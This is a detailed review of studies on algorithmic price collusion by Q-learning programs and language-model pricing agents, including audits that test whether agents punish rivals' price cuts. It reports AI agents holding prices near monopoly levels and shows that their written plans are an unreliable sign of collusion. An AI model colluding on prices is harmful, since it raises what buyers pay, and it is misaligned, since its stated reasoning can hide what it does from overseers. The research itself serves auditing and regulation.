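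Den Boer and colleagues used the two-price market to show why the method is so slow. The collusive strategy their programs found most often was to charge the high price if both firms had charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise, which punishes a cheat for one period. But cooperating isn't worthwhile when a rival mostly picks at random, so this strategy becomes an equilibrium only when the probability of a random choice falls below 0.292. With β at 0.0001, the probability took 12,308 periods to fall that far.

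By then most programs had learned to set the low price, and they could discover the benefit of joint high prices only if both programs in a run experimented with the high price in the same period. The chance of that was about 1 in 47 in period 12,308 and 1 in 12,000 by period 40,000. This strategy emerged in 41% of the runs, while about half ended in no equilibrium.

The programs colluded less often when they experimented for less time. When den Boer and colleagues made experimentation fade ten times faster, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell from 46% to 16%, and to 1% when it faded a hundred times faster.

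Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection, noting that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. They also tested how well training in a simulator would carry over to a real market by pairing trained programs with new partners and switching experimentation off. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old partner. The index then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but this still took tens of thousands of periods, or about a year of repricing every 15 minutes. The delay matters less in financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days. Researchers have since tried Q-learning in simulated dealer markets.

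### Faulty learning or strategy

A Q-learner updates its value estimate only for the price it has charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that also update their estimates for every other price, using the profit each would have earned. In the two-price market, a program that has just earned 0.3375 at the high price would also record that the low price would have earned 0.3679. Den Boer and colleagues report that this change led to competitive prices.

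Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered a different part of the criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They point out that the programs Asker and colleagues tested that update one price at a time explored mechanically, whereas those in earlier studies explored at random. They maintain that such programs do learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random. This defends the 2020 result for firms whose software learns only from the prices it charges. A firm that can estimate what it would have sold at other prices has the information to use the faster method, which leads to a more competitive outcome.

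High prices can also result from poor experimentation. Klein describes a study by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai in which sellers' programs ignored their rivals and tried whichever price had the highest potential profit. When demand was not too noisy, the programs began testing the same prices at the same time. Two sellers that always move together earn 0.3375 at the high price and 0.2229 at the low one, so they never find out that undercutting would earn 0.3679. The same error raises prices in Cao and Hu's model of retraining, and it involves no punishment.

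More experimentation generally raised prices in the Q-learning experiments, whereas it should have lowered them if that were the main cause. Calvano and colleagues found the highest profits where experimentation was extensive, up to a point. In den Boer and colleagues' market, the share of collusive equilibria rose when experimentation faded more slowly. But about half of the runs in that market settled on strategies that were not equilibria, so an observer who saw only high prices could not tell whether they came from an equilibrium.

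More recent work has moved from simulation towards proof. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) derives conditions on the values in the table under which high prices become permanent once experimentation ends.

### Would a firm choose a colluding program?

By the time den Boer and colleagues' critique appeared in *Management Science* in 2026, the dispute had narrowed. The 2022 version concluded that Q-learning gave no reason for alarm. The published *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria, but argues that they take too long to matter to a firm. It also objects that the competitors in these simulations all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. It suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise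 so closely.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, addressed this objection by letting each firm choose its software. They trained 1,000 policies in 500 games in the logit market. They sorted the policies by how much each earned with its training partner and how much it earned against an opponent designed to do as well as possible against it. This produced three groups: those that colluded little, those that colluded but were easy to exploit, and those that colluded and resisted exploitation.

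A firm chose from ten combinations, each pairing one of these groups, or an untrained program, with a learning rate for use in the market. No policy competed against its own training partner, and profits were measured over 10,000 rounds, or about three months of repricing every 15 minutes.

When both firms had costs of 1, there was an equilibrium in which both chose an exploitable colluding policy with a high learning rate, and the profit index was around 0.70. In a second equilibrium, the firms mixed this choice with more robust policies, and the index was around 0.50. So collusion can survive even when time is realistically limited and firms can choose freely among these programs. The high learning rate matters because it lets an exploitable policy adapt before the rival has taken much advantage of it. Untrained programs also reached about 0.65 when paired with each other, but most trained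 ones could exploit them, so a rational firm would not pick them.

Luo and colleagues found less collusion when the firms' costs differed. When one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost firm did best with a policy that colluded little, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 with an even larger cost gap, but their firms could not switch to different software. Luo and colleagues also found less collusion over shorter horizons and when firms could start with more pessimistic estimates of future profit, which amounts to expecting an uncooperative rival.

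Real firms rarely have identical costs, so the unequal case is probably the better guide. The test was also narrow, because both firms had to use Q-learning, trained in the same market in which they later competed, and knew each other's costs. In the equal-cost market, none of the ten options earned an average index above 0.41 against an opponent drawn at random from the same ten.

Policies that had trained together reached an index above 0.80 with little or no further learning. This may help investigators, because two firms whose programs cooperate without a period of adjustment may have coordinated beforehand.

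Luo and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, using four prices and 50 rounds. This time, each firm chose its agent's instructions and the record of past play the agent could read. The agents earned close to the monopoly profit in two equilibria. In one, they had read a record of play against a partner that copied its opponent's last move, and in the other, a record of play against a Q-learner that colluded robustly. Agents with no record charged the competitive price unless the game began with high prices. All the agents had stopped changing their strategies after about 30 rounds.

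## Experiments with language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, but language models can do it within 300. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The paper's August 2026 revision also reports high prices with a newer model.

### Two wordings of one instruction

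Fish and colleagues used the two-firm logit market, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each firm has its own agent, and the agents interact only through the prices they charge. They work much like Tran and Yu's agents, but they see both firms' prices and their own sales and profits for the last 100 periods instead of 30. Instead of a short note, each agent keeps two files, one of plans and one of insights, which the model rewrites every period. The prompt also gives the unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy. It omits the demand curve and the fact that the rival is also software.

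In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept the files between periods, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them.

Every agent's top priority was to maximise long-run profit, but the researchers varied a few phrases in the instructions. The "profit" wording included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "volume" wording allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Each wording was tested in 21 runs of 300 periods, and both agents in a run received the same wording.

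Over the last 50 periods, agents with the volume wording charged 1.69 on average and earned 0.286 each, which gives a profit index of 0.55. Agents with the profit wording charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and agents given either wording answered yes in all 20 trials. The profit wording therefore did not work by hiding the benefits of a low price. It seems to have changed what the model emphasised.

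A third wording kept the volume text and added that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as under the volume wording. But the instruction gave no discount rate, so an agent could follow it and still be patient enough to collude.

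When one firm used the profit wording and the other used the volume wording, both still charged more than the competitive price. The firm with the volume wording charged less and earned more than its rival. A seller whose rival uses the profit wording therefore has some reason to choose the more competitive volume wording.

### Rewriting an agent's plans

The agents often give reasons for their prices in their plans, but a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it chooses. Fish and colleagues tested the connection with a method they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence they chose, and recorded the price the agent then set.

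The researchers implanted three sentences, taken from other plans, that warned against starting a price war. They tested each sentence in all 42 runs, for both agents and in each of periods 2 to 13, which produced 3,024 prices. On average, these prices were 0.039 higher than those the agents had originally set in the same periods. The increase was 0.058 with the volume wording and 0.020 with the profit wording, perhaps because agents with the profit wording were already avoiding price wars.

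The researchers also emptied the insights file each time, which alone could have changed prices. But they also emptied it in a second experiment, where they implanted sentences favouring undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. Emptying the file cannot explain both this fall and the rise in the first experiment, so the content of the plan does affect the price.

The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. It might build up over many periods, but the experiment recorded only the next price. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans explicitly mentioned a price war. Concern about price wars therefore contributes to the high prices, but it does not explain most of the increase.

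Fish and colleagues also measured how agents reacted to each other's prices after the first 100 periods. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent with the profit wording cut its own price by about 0.01 in the next period, and one with the volume wording cut it by about 0.002. The researchers consider these reactions consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a firm that cares only about current profit would react more strongly, by about 0.04 for every 0.10, since its best price in this market falls from 1.66 to 1.473 when its rival's price falls from 1.925 to 1.473. Reactions as weak as the agents' could come from sluggish competition as easily as from punishment, which is why Tran and Yu later audited such agents for enforcement.

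### Auctions and newer models

In auctions, whether agents colluded or competed depended on the wording of their prompts. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to about v and leave almost no profit, whereas two agents that both bid zero would earn 0.5v each on average. In 12 runs with each prompt, agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 0.115v, while agents told that higher bids win more often earned 0.006v.

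In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released two months earlier, using the profit wording and 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 0.272, for a profit index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level but gained less from it than GPT-4, which had earned close to the monopoly profit with the same wording. Two firms that both charged 1.79 would earn 0.325 each, so the lower average profit means that prices varied widely, either between runs or between the two firms in a run.

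A pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran five markets for 30 periods, using the profit wording with the more recent GPT-6-Luna. In three of them, both firms' prices settled in a range from the midpoint between the competitive and monopoly prices up to 20% above the monopoly price. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price.

### Letting software write the instructions

If a few phrases can move prices this much, a firm that tunes its instructions for profit might unintentionally arrive at collusive ones. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.2. Two agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. Another language model then read the records and rewrote a page of strategic advice that both agents shared. This happened three times. The rewriting model was instructed to keep the advice general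 and not to use it to pass secret messages.

Prices were already above the competitive level without advice. Total profit did not change significantly over the three rounds, but prices became steadier and the two firms shared the profit more evenly. Each firm's profit also moved closer to its monopoly benchmark. The same pattern appeared in four markets that the rewriting model had not seen.

The final advice told agents to keep a stable discount relative to other sellers, to avoid ties and to avoid being the most expensive. Tian interprets this as tacit coordination, since stable discounts let prices move in parallel. But a competitive seller would do some of this too, and two sellers cannot both be the cheaper one. The agents shared one text, which was revised using both firms' results, so the experiment resembles two shops using the same vendor's pricing tool more than two rivals tuning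 their own. It doesn't show what separate tuning would produce. The trial was also short, with three rounds in four markets.

### Differences in patience and data

The agents in most of these experiments are identical, while real competitors have different goals, data and software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, varied these one at a time in the logit market. The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic agents, so that only the current period's profit counted for the myopic ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the firms' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

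Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two myopic agents charged almost exactly the competitive price. When a patient agent faced a myopic one, the average was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When both were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58, or 7% above.

Theory predicts that missing data will weaken collusion. Suppose a firm notices its rival's price cut only with probability ρ, and both firms charge the competitive price forever once it does. With D, M and N again standing for the profits from cheating, colluding and competing, cheating does not pay if

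δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − M + ρ(M − N))

In the logit market, the threshold rises from 0.39 when the firm notices every price cut to 0.87 when it notices one in ten. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices can still notice a drop in its own sales, which may be why prices stayed somewhat above the competitive level.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that prices depend on the information the agent receives. They started from a design like that of Fish and colleagues and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed high when the agent had to choose from a list of 21 prices or give a probability for each price on the list. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the period-by-period history with a summary.

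Bichler and colleagues then tested a more competitive market, in which the goods are identical and the firm with the lower price makes every sale. Agents that saw the full history still kept prices well above cost. When agents instead read summaries and revised their price probabilities only every 25 or 50 periods, prices gradually fell to about the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

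### More sellers, and a correction

Keppo and colleagues report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, and that prices were only 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. These percentages are too low because every market was measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers compete. The table shows the benchmarks recalculated from the pricing condition for the logit market.

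| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Lift over 1.47, as published | Lift over the correct price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

The three-seller price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size, but a language model might also choose it because it is a round number. Prices with four sellers are above the competitive level by the same percentage as prices with two. Prices with five sellers never settled, and the lowest price in the final period averaged 1.51, which is still 15% above the competitive level. Adding sellers made prices lower and less stable but did not bring them down to the competitive level.

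The results for unequal patience and data also look weaker in a second model. Keppo and colleagues repeated those tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. The average was 2.00 when one agent was myopic and 2.09 when one lacked data, so both kinds of difference still lowered prices, but not to below the monopoly level. Two firms that both charge 2.31 earn about 0.24 each, and at 2.00 they earn 0.33. Unequal patience therefore brought this pair closer to the best result for a cartel. (A plain instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect on prices.)

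Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a trained Q-learner. Prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level and did not stabilize, which they attribute to the difference between the algorithms. But Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learners lose most of their collusive profit when they are paired with any new partner, including another Q-learner, so the new pairing may explain much of the result.

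### Four models from four companies

Rival shops may well buy pricing tools built on different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated four sellers in the logit market using the cheapest current models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Lee tested eleven combinations, each with 20 runs of 200 periods. In four combinations, one model ran all the sellers; in six, two models ran two sellers each; and in one, each seller ran on a different model. All the agents were given the same short version of the profit wording and saw the last 20 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

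When one model ran all four sellers, the profit index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers' prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, and they lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition.

| Mix | Profit index | Average index of the same models unmixed | Average price | Model that earned most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
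| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | Claude |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | DeepSeek |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | DeepSeek |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | Gemini |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | Claude |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | DeepSeek |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | Claude |

Gemini keeps prices higher in these markets because it starts with a higher price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped reacting. Prices in a market with two Gemini sellers tend to start falling from a higher level, so they also stop at a higher level. In the market with all four models, the single Gemini seller was not enough to keep the price up, and half of the runs ended near the competitive level.

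When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept prices up, but DeepSeek profited more from them. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. The high prices in these markets therefore seem to result more from inertia than from the threat of retaliation.

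GPT earned the least in every mix of models. It also kept prices from stabilizing, because it made small price changes almost constantly and the other models responded. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers reached a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

Most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance. None of the seven differences remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, though the result for all four models remains significant in a second test. The mix of Gemini and GPT lowered the profit index in one batch of runs and raised it in another a day later. Lee notes that the ranking of models will soon be out of date.

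### Whether variety protects buyers

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, and suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithms. Lee finds that variety alone makes no reliable difference. The profit index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across unmixed ones, a gap that is not statistically significant.

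Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the corresponding unmixed markets, while Keppo and colleagues compare theirs with two patient agents, the most collusive pair. Two patient agents charged 1.80 and two myopic agents charged 1.47, so Lee's method gives a benchmark of about 1.64 for a patient agent facing a myopic one. The actual price was 1.62. The price fell from 1.80 because one seller was told to ignore the future, and the difference between the sellers added almost nothing. With GPT-5-mini, the benchmark is 1.68 and the actual price was 2.00, so mixing raised prices by this measure. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which both agents lacked data, so the same check can't be made for differences in data.

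Both experiments also found mixes of models that leave prices high. When Keppo and colleagues paired their model with a version less than half its size, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude together were more profitable than either alone. A regulator who counted the AI companies supplying a market would have rated that mix safer than a market with only one.

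The two experiments differ on who benefits from leading. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model set the high price early, waited for the smaller one to follow, and then undercut it slightly, charging 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices, the leader earns 0.34 and the follower 0.30. In Lee's markets, the followers undercut the leaders. Leading does not seem to determine who profits, and in both cases the seller with the slightly lower price earned more.

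The strongest support for variety comes from Lee's market with all four models, where consumers kept 94% of the benefit they would have had from competition rather than monopoly. Even there, 3 of the 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit and another 7 ended with partial collusion. Whether some seller keeps undercutting seems to matter more for buyers than how many different models are in use.

### Entry, buyers and human review

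All of these markets have a fixed set of sellers, but in a real market, profits close to the monopoly level would attract new ones. The results for different numbers of sellers suggest that a fourth firm would help buyers, but those agents all started together, so none joined a market where prices were already high. The closest test is the pilot in *Sticky Collusion*, which replaced one of the two agents after 30 periods with a new one that had no memory of the market. In the three markets that had been colluding, this usually broke the pattern, but prices rose because the new agents started near the price ceiling in their prompt. An entrant that uses a language model may therefore not begin by undercutting existing sellers.

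The simulated buyers follow a formula. They do not wait for sales, remember which shop overcharged them, negotiate or use shopping agents of their own. Such agents could make buyers more sensitive to price, which would make undercutting more attractive. They could also have weaknesses that sellers exploit. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shoppers. The sellers' agents also cannot send each other messages, although agents in some other experiments can.

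Every price in these experiments takes effect immediately. Bichler and colleagues note that some commercial systems instead prepare price changes for a person to approve. A manager would probably have intervened in the 4 of 20 runs where Lee's Gemini sellers all stayed at 3.00, because each was earning less than half the competitive profit. The Claude sellers priced at about 1.91 and earned more than twice the competitive profit, so a manager would have had little reason to change anything.

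## Do the agents punish price cuts, or only charge high prices?

Two pricing agents that both charge 2.00 in the logit market, where the competitive price is 1.473, may be maintaining a cartel. Each would answer a price cut with cuts of its own, so neither gains by undercutting. Or they may just be charging twice their cost, and would ignore a price cut. Prices and profits are identical in both cases.

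The remedy depends on whether the agents punish price cuts. If they don't, the high price may fall as soon as one firm rewrites its agent's instructions or a new seller undercuts the others. If they do, a firm that tries this loses money and has a reason to stop. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) adds that a regulator can monitor high prices whatever their cause, but can deter only an agent that carries a rule.

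Market data rarely show whether agents punish price cuts or only charge high prices, because they record what firms did, not how a rival would have reacted to a cut that nobody made. In a simulated market, researchers can return to an earlier point, make the cut, and see how rivals react. Tran and Yu based an audit of four tests on this idea.

### The four tests

The main test copies a running market and forces one agent to cut its price in the copy. For example, if both firms charge 1.81, one firm in the copy charges 1.63 for a single period, a cut of 10%, and then both markets continue. If the other firm's next price is 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1 per unit of the cut. The copy and the original share the price history, the agents' notes and the random numbers used to generate the models' answers. When Tran and Yu copied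 markets without forcing a cut, 94% to 98% of the answers agreed for models they ran themselves, but only 23% to 45% agreed for models they reached through OpenAI's service, so the results for those models are noisier.

A firm that cares only about current profit would also respond to this cut, lowering its own price by a little over 0.4 for each unit of the cut. Tran and Yu say that an agent is punishing the cut only if it lowers its price by clearly more than this and the cut does not pay.

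The second test uses placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rivals or an agent told that only the current period counts. If a placebo behaves like the agent under audit, a collusive strategy does not explain that behavior.

The third test changes the currency unit or, in a trading market, the volume of trade. Neither change should move the index, so if an agent's index does move, the agent is following a rule about the numbers themselves.

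Finally, Tran and Yu checked that the audit detects agents known to punish price cuts. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to charge the monopoly price and respond to any cut by charging the competitive price for one period. It lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, and the cut lost money.

### A second look at Q-learning

Q-learners trained as in Calvano and colleagues' study also appear to punish price cuts. When a rival cut its price, they lowered theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the rival lost money on the cut. But Tran and Yu found that they lowered their price by almost as much when the rival raised its price, which would be odd behavior for a cartel.

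Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning in 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and found that a one-period price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs. They then calculated the most profitable plan against each program's fixed strategy, letting the other program deviate for as long as that was profitable. That plan raised profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could against their partner. Calvano and colleagues had put the average shortfall at just 0.2%, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as covering only single departures from the learned strategy.

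Prices recover after a cut for a mechanical reason. Two fixed programs that react to only 225 possible pairs of previous prices must eventually repeat themselves. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even programs with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

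Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each program with a scripted rival that cooperated until it was undercut, then competed forever. In 77% of cases, the program undercut this rival within four periods and permanently lost the high price.

These programs make a simple price cut unprofitable, which is enforcement in Tran and Yu's sense, but they do not deter a firm that cheats more patiently. However, a firm would need a copy of its rival's table to calculate the best way to cheat, and a rival that kept learning would change its strategy while the firm carried out the plan. The gain from cheating also shrank to 10.4% in five pairs that, like Calvano and colleagues' programs, trained until their strategies settled.

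### What training teaches small language models

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. The model played the pricing game many times, and the training made a price more likely if it led to above-average profit in that period and later ones. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged several times the monopoly price, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival's prices.

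The agent's learned strategy depended on the opponent it trained against. For each opponent, the table shows how the agent from the first run played against a copy of itself after training. The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Opponent in training | Usual price | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | What the cut earns the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
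| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agent trained against copies of itself and learned to add 0.50 to its cost, whatever its rival did. The resulting price is close to the competitive price, so a cut loses money even if the rival doesn't punish it. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, the agent still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

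In all three runs, the agent faced a rival that copied its prices, learned that undercutting was unprofitable, and kept its price high. It never learned to punish price cuts, because this rival never cut first. Two copies of the agent therefore earn cartel profits, even though either could earn more by undercutting the other.

The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. It stopped cutting only if the agent responded with a price war, charging at least 0.1 less than both the rival's reduced price and the competitive price. The rival then made no cuts for the next ten periods. Price wars would have earned the agent 5% more than matching the cuts, but it didn't learn to start them in any of the nine runs. The model had tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try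 every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience.

The agent learned to match the cheat's last price instead, which was profitable at once because the cheat went back to the monopoly price anyway. When two copies of this agent played each other, this matching worked as punishment. They enforced a high price in four of the nine runs, two of them narrowly. In three others, they took turns matching a price cut, and the agent that cut first ended up better off. In the last two, prices often fell to cost or below.

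Even where punishment works, it is weak. At a price of 2.00, each firm earns 0.333. A firm that drops to 1.80 for one period earns 0.421, a gain of 0.088. If it then returns to 2.00 while its rival matches the 1.80, it earns 0.237, a loss of 0.097 that nearly cancels out the gain. Cuts of up to 5% raised profit even when the rival matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms earn more at a slightly lower price. Cuts of 20% lost money in all seven runs where the copies kept prices high.

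The pairs in the second and third rows of the table charge the same prices and earn practically the same profits, so nobody could use market records to tell them apart. The audit showed a difference even when Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market. The agent that had trained against the cheat matched its rival's price cut in full, while the other agent ignored its rival's cut.

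With only nine runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often such training produces enforcement is wide, from 14% to 79%. Among larger Qwen models and a small Llama model from Meta, three of nine pairs enforced a high price.

### The same tests in a trading market

Tran and Yu repeated the audit in the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of financial trading. A few informed traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders. Others trade at random, and a market maker who sees only total orders sets the price. A large order moves the price against the trader who places it, so informed traders in a cartel would place smaller orders. With two informed traders and a standard volume of random trading, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value under competition and 0.53 in a cartel, and the cartel earns an eighth more than the two would by competing.

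The volume of random trading is called the market's depth. In a market four times as deep, informed traders should place orders four times as large, but most language models hardly adjusted theirs unless they reasoned before answering. If two traders always order b times the asset's value, then at depth s their index is

index = 4 × (1 − 1.41 × b/s)

where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel. With b = 0.88, the formula gives −6.0 at a depth of 0.5 and 1.5 at a depth of 2. Two Qwen3-8B agents scored −5.1 and 1.4. An observer would see reckless competition in the thin market and a cartel in the deep one, yet the agents were following nearly the same rule in both.

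No language model punished in this market unless it was instructed to. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on agents without such instructions, and the rival's response was statistically significant in two, about as many as chance would produce. Among the trained agents, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the asset's value. It earned as much as a cartel in the deep market by doing this, but it placed the same orders when it traded alone.

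Q-learners also traded less than competitors would, with an index of 0.86. A Q-learner that placed a larger order earned more, and its rivals never reacted. Placebo Q-learners that counted only current-period profit, so that later punishment could not deter them, traded even less. Large orders sometimes lose money by chance, and the programs then stop trying them. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had described this bias in their own trading simulations. When Tran and Yu let the programs also learn from orders they had not placed, the index fell to about zero.

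### The one prompted model that punished

Of nine language models that set prices from instructions, without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several of the others looked collusive until the researchers changed the currency. Two Qwen3-32B agents charged close to the monopoly price, with a price index of 0.96, but the index dropped to 0.25 when all amounts were ten times as large. These agents followed price cuts by slightly more than the baseline, but so did their placebos, which had no reason to punish.

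Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 in eight sessions of 100 periods, using the profit wording and memory files from Fish and colleagues. After a 10% price cut, the rival lowered its own price by 1.01 per unit of the cut, well above the baseline of 0.37. Placebo agents lowered theirs by 0.45, close to their own baseline of 0.40.

Yet only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. In a third session, both firms charged about 2.56 and earned less than they would have under competition. Prices in the other five were low, unequal or still falling at the end. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant. An agent that would punish a price cut can therefore still fail to reach a profitable price with its rival.

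The example of a cut from 1.81 to 1.63 matches one of the two cartel-like sessions. One agent in that session wrote in its plan that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu restarted the session with the same history and plans, but told the agents that only the current period counted. The agents then lowered their prices by 0.40 for every 1.00 a rival cut, about as much as a firm maximising current profit would. They matched cuts in full only when future profit counted, which is good evidence that the matching was strategic. The result also makes the distinction between the two remedies less clear, because changing one sentence of the instructions was enough to stop the punishment.

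The cut's profitability was less informative. The cut lost about as much against the placebo as against the punishing agent, partly because the cheating agent's own later prices also changed. The conclusion about GPT-5.2 therefore rests on the size of the response to the cut. The restarted session supplied only four forced cuts, and the researchers had picked the two cartel-like sessions for closer study after seeing their prices.

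### Fear of a price war that may never come

Fish and colleagues concluded that fear of price wars helped keep their GPT-4 agents' prices high. Their evidence was that the agents' prices tended to follow their rivals' and that implanted warnings about price wars raised prices.

Tran and Yu's placebos weaken the first piece of evidence. GPT-4 with the profit wording had moved its price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 change in its rival's previous price. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, moved its price by 0.21 when its instructions said that only the current period counted. When the same model pursued long-run profit with more reasoning, it moved its price by 0.11, almost the same as GPT-4, but by only 0.05 for each 1.00 of a forced cut. The method can also miss real punishment. If two agents both charge 2.00 in nearly every period, there are too few price changes to analyse, even if each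 agent would punish a cut.

The implanted warnings are better evidence, because they show that an agent's plan can change its price. But an agent may act on such a plan whether or not its rival would retaliate. When agents that had trained against a copying rival met copies of themselves, each kept its price high although the other would have ignored a cut. Something similar may have happened in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where a patient agent held its price at 1.65 and wrote that it was avoiding a price war, although its rival had been told to ignore the future and so had no reason to punish a cut. Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, since neither Tran and Yu nor Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found agents' written reasoning to be a reliable sign of collusion.

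The two accounts are compatible. Caution about price wars can help keep prices up even if no agent would start one, and Fish and colleagues measured only a modest effect. Tran and Yu did not audit GPT-4, so we don't know whether the agents in the original experiment would have responded to a forced price cut, but GPT-5.2's behaviour makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that they would have.

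### How far the audit reaches

Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters for about 100,000 periods of play, while Q-learners train for millions. Larger models or longer training might produce the price wars that these models did not learn. The language models' test sessions were also short, at 60 to 200 periods, compared with 300 in Fish and colleagues' main experiment. GPT-5.2 was the only model from OpenAI's paid service that Tran and Yu tested on pricing, and they tested no other developer's leading models.

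Both markets are highly simplified. The pricing game has two firms and fixed demand, and the trading model has one asset and no order book. Traders also did not punish each other when they could exchange one short message per period, but agents with more room to negotiate might.

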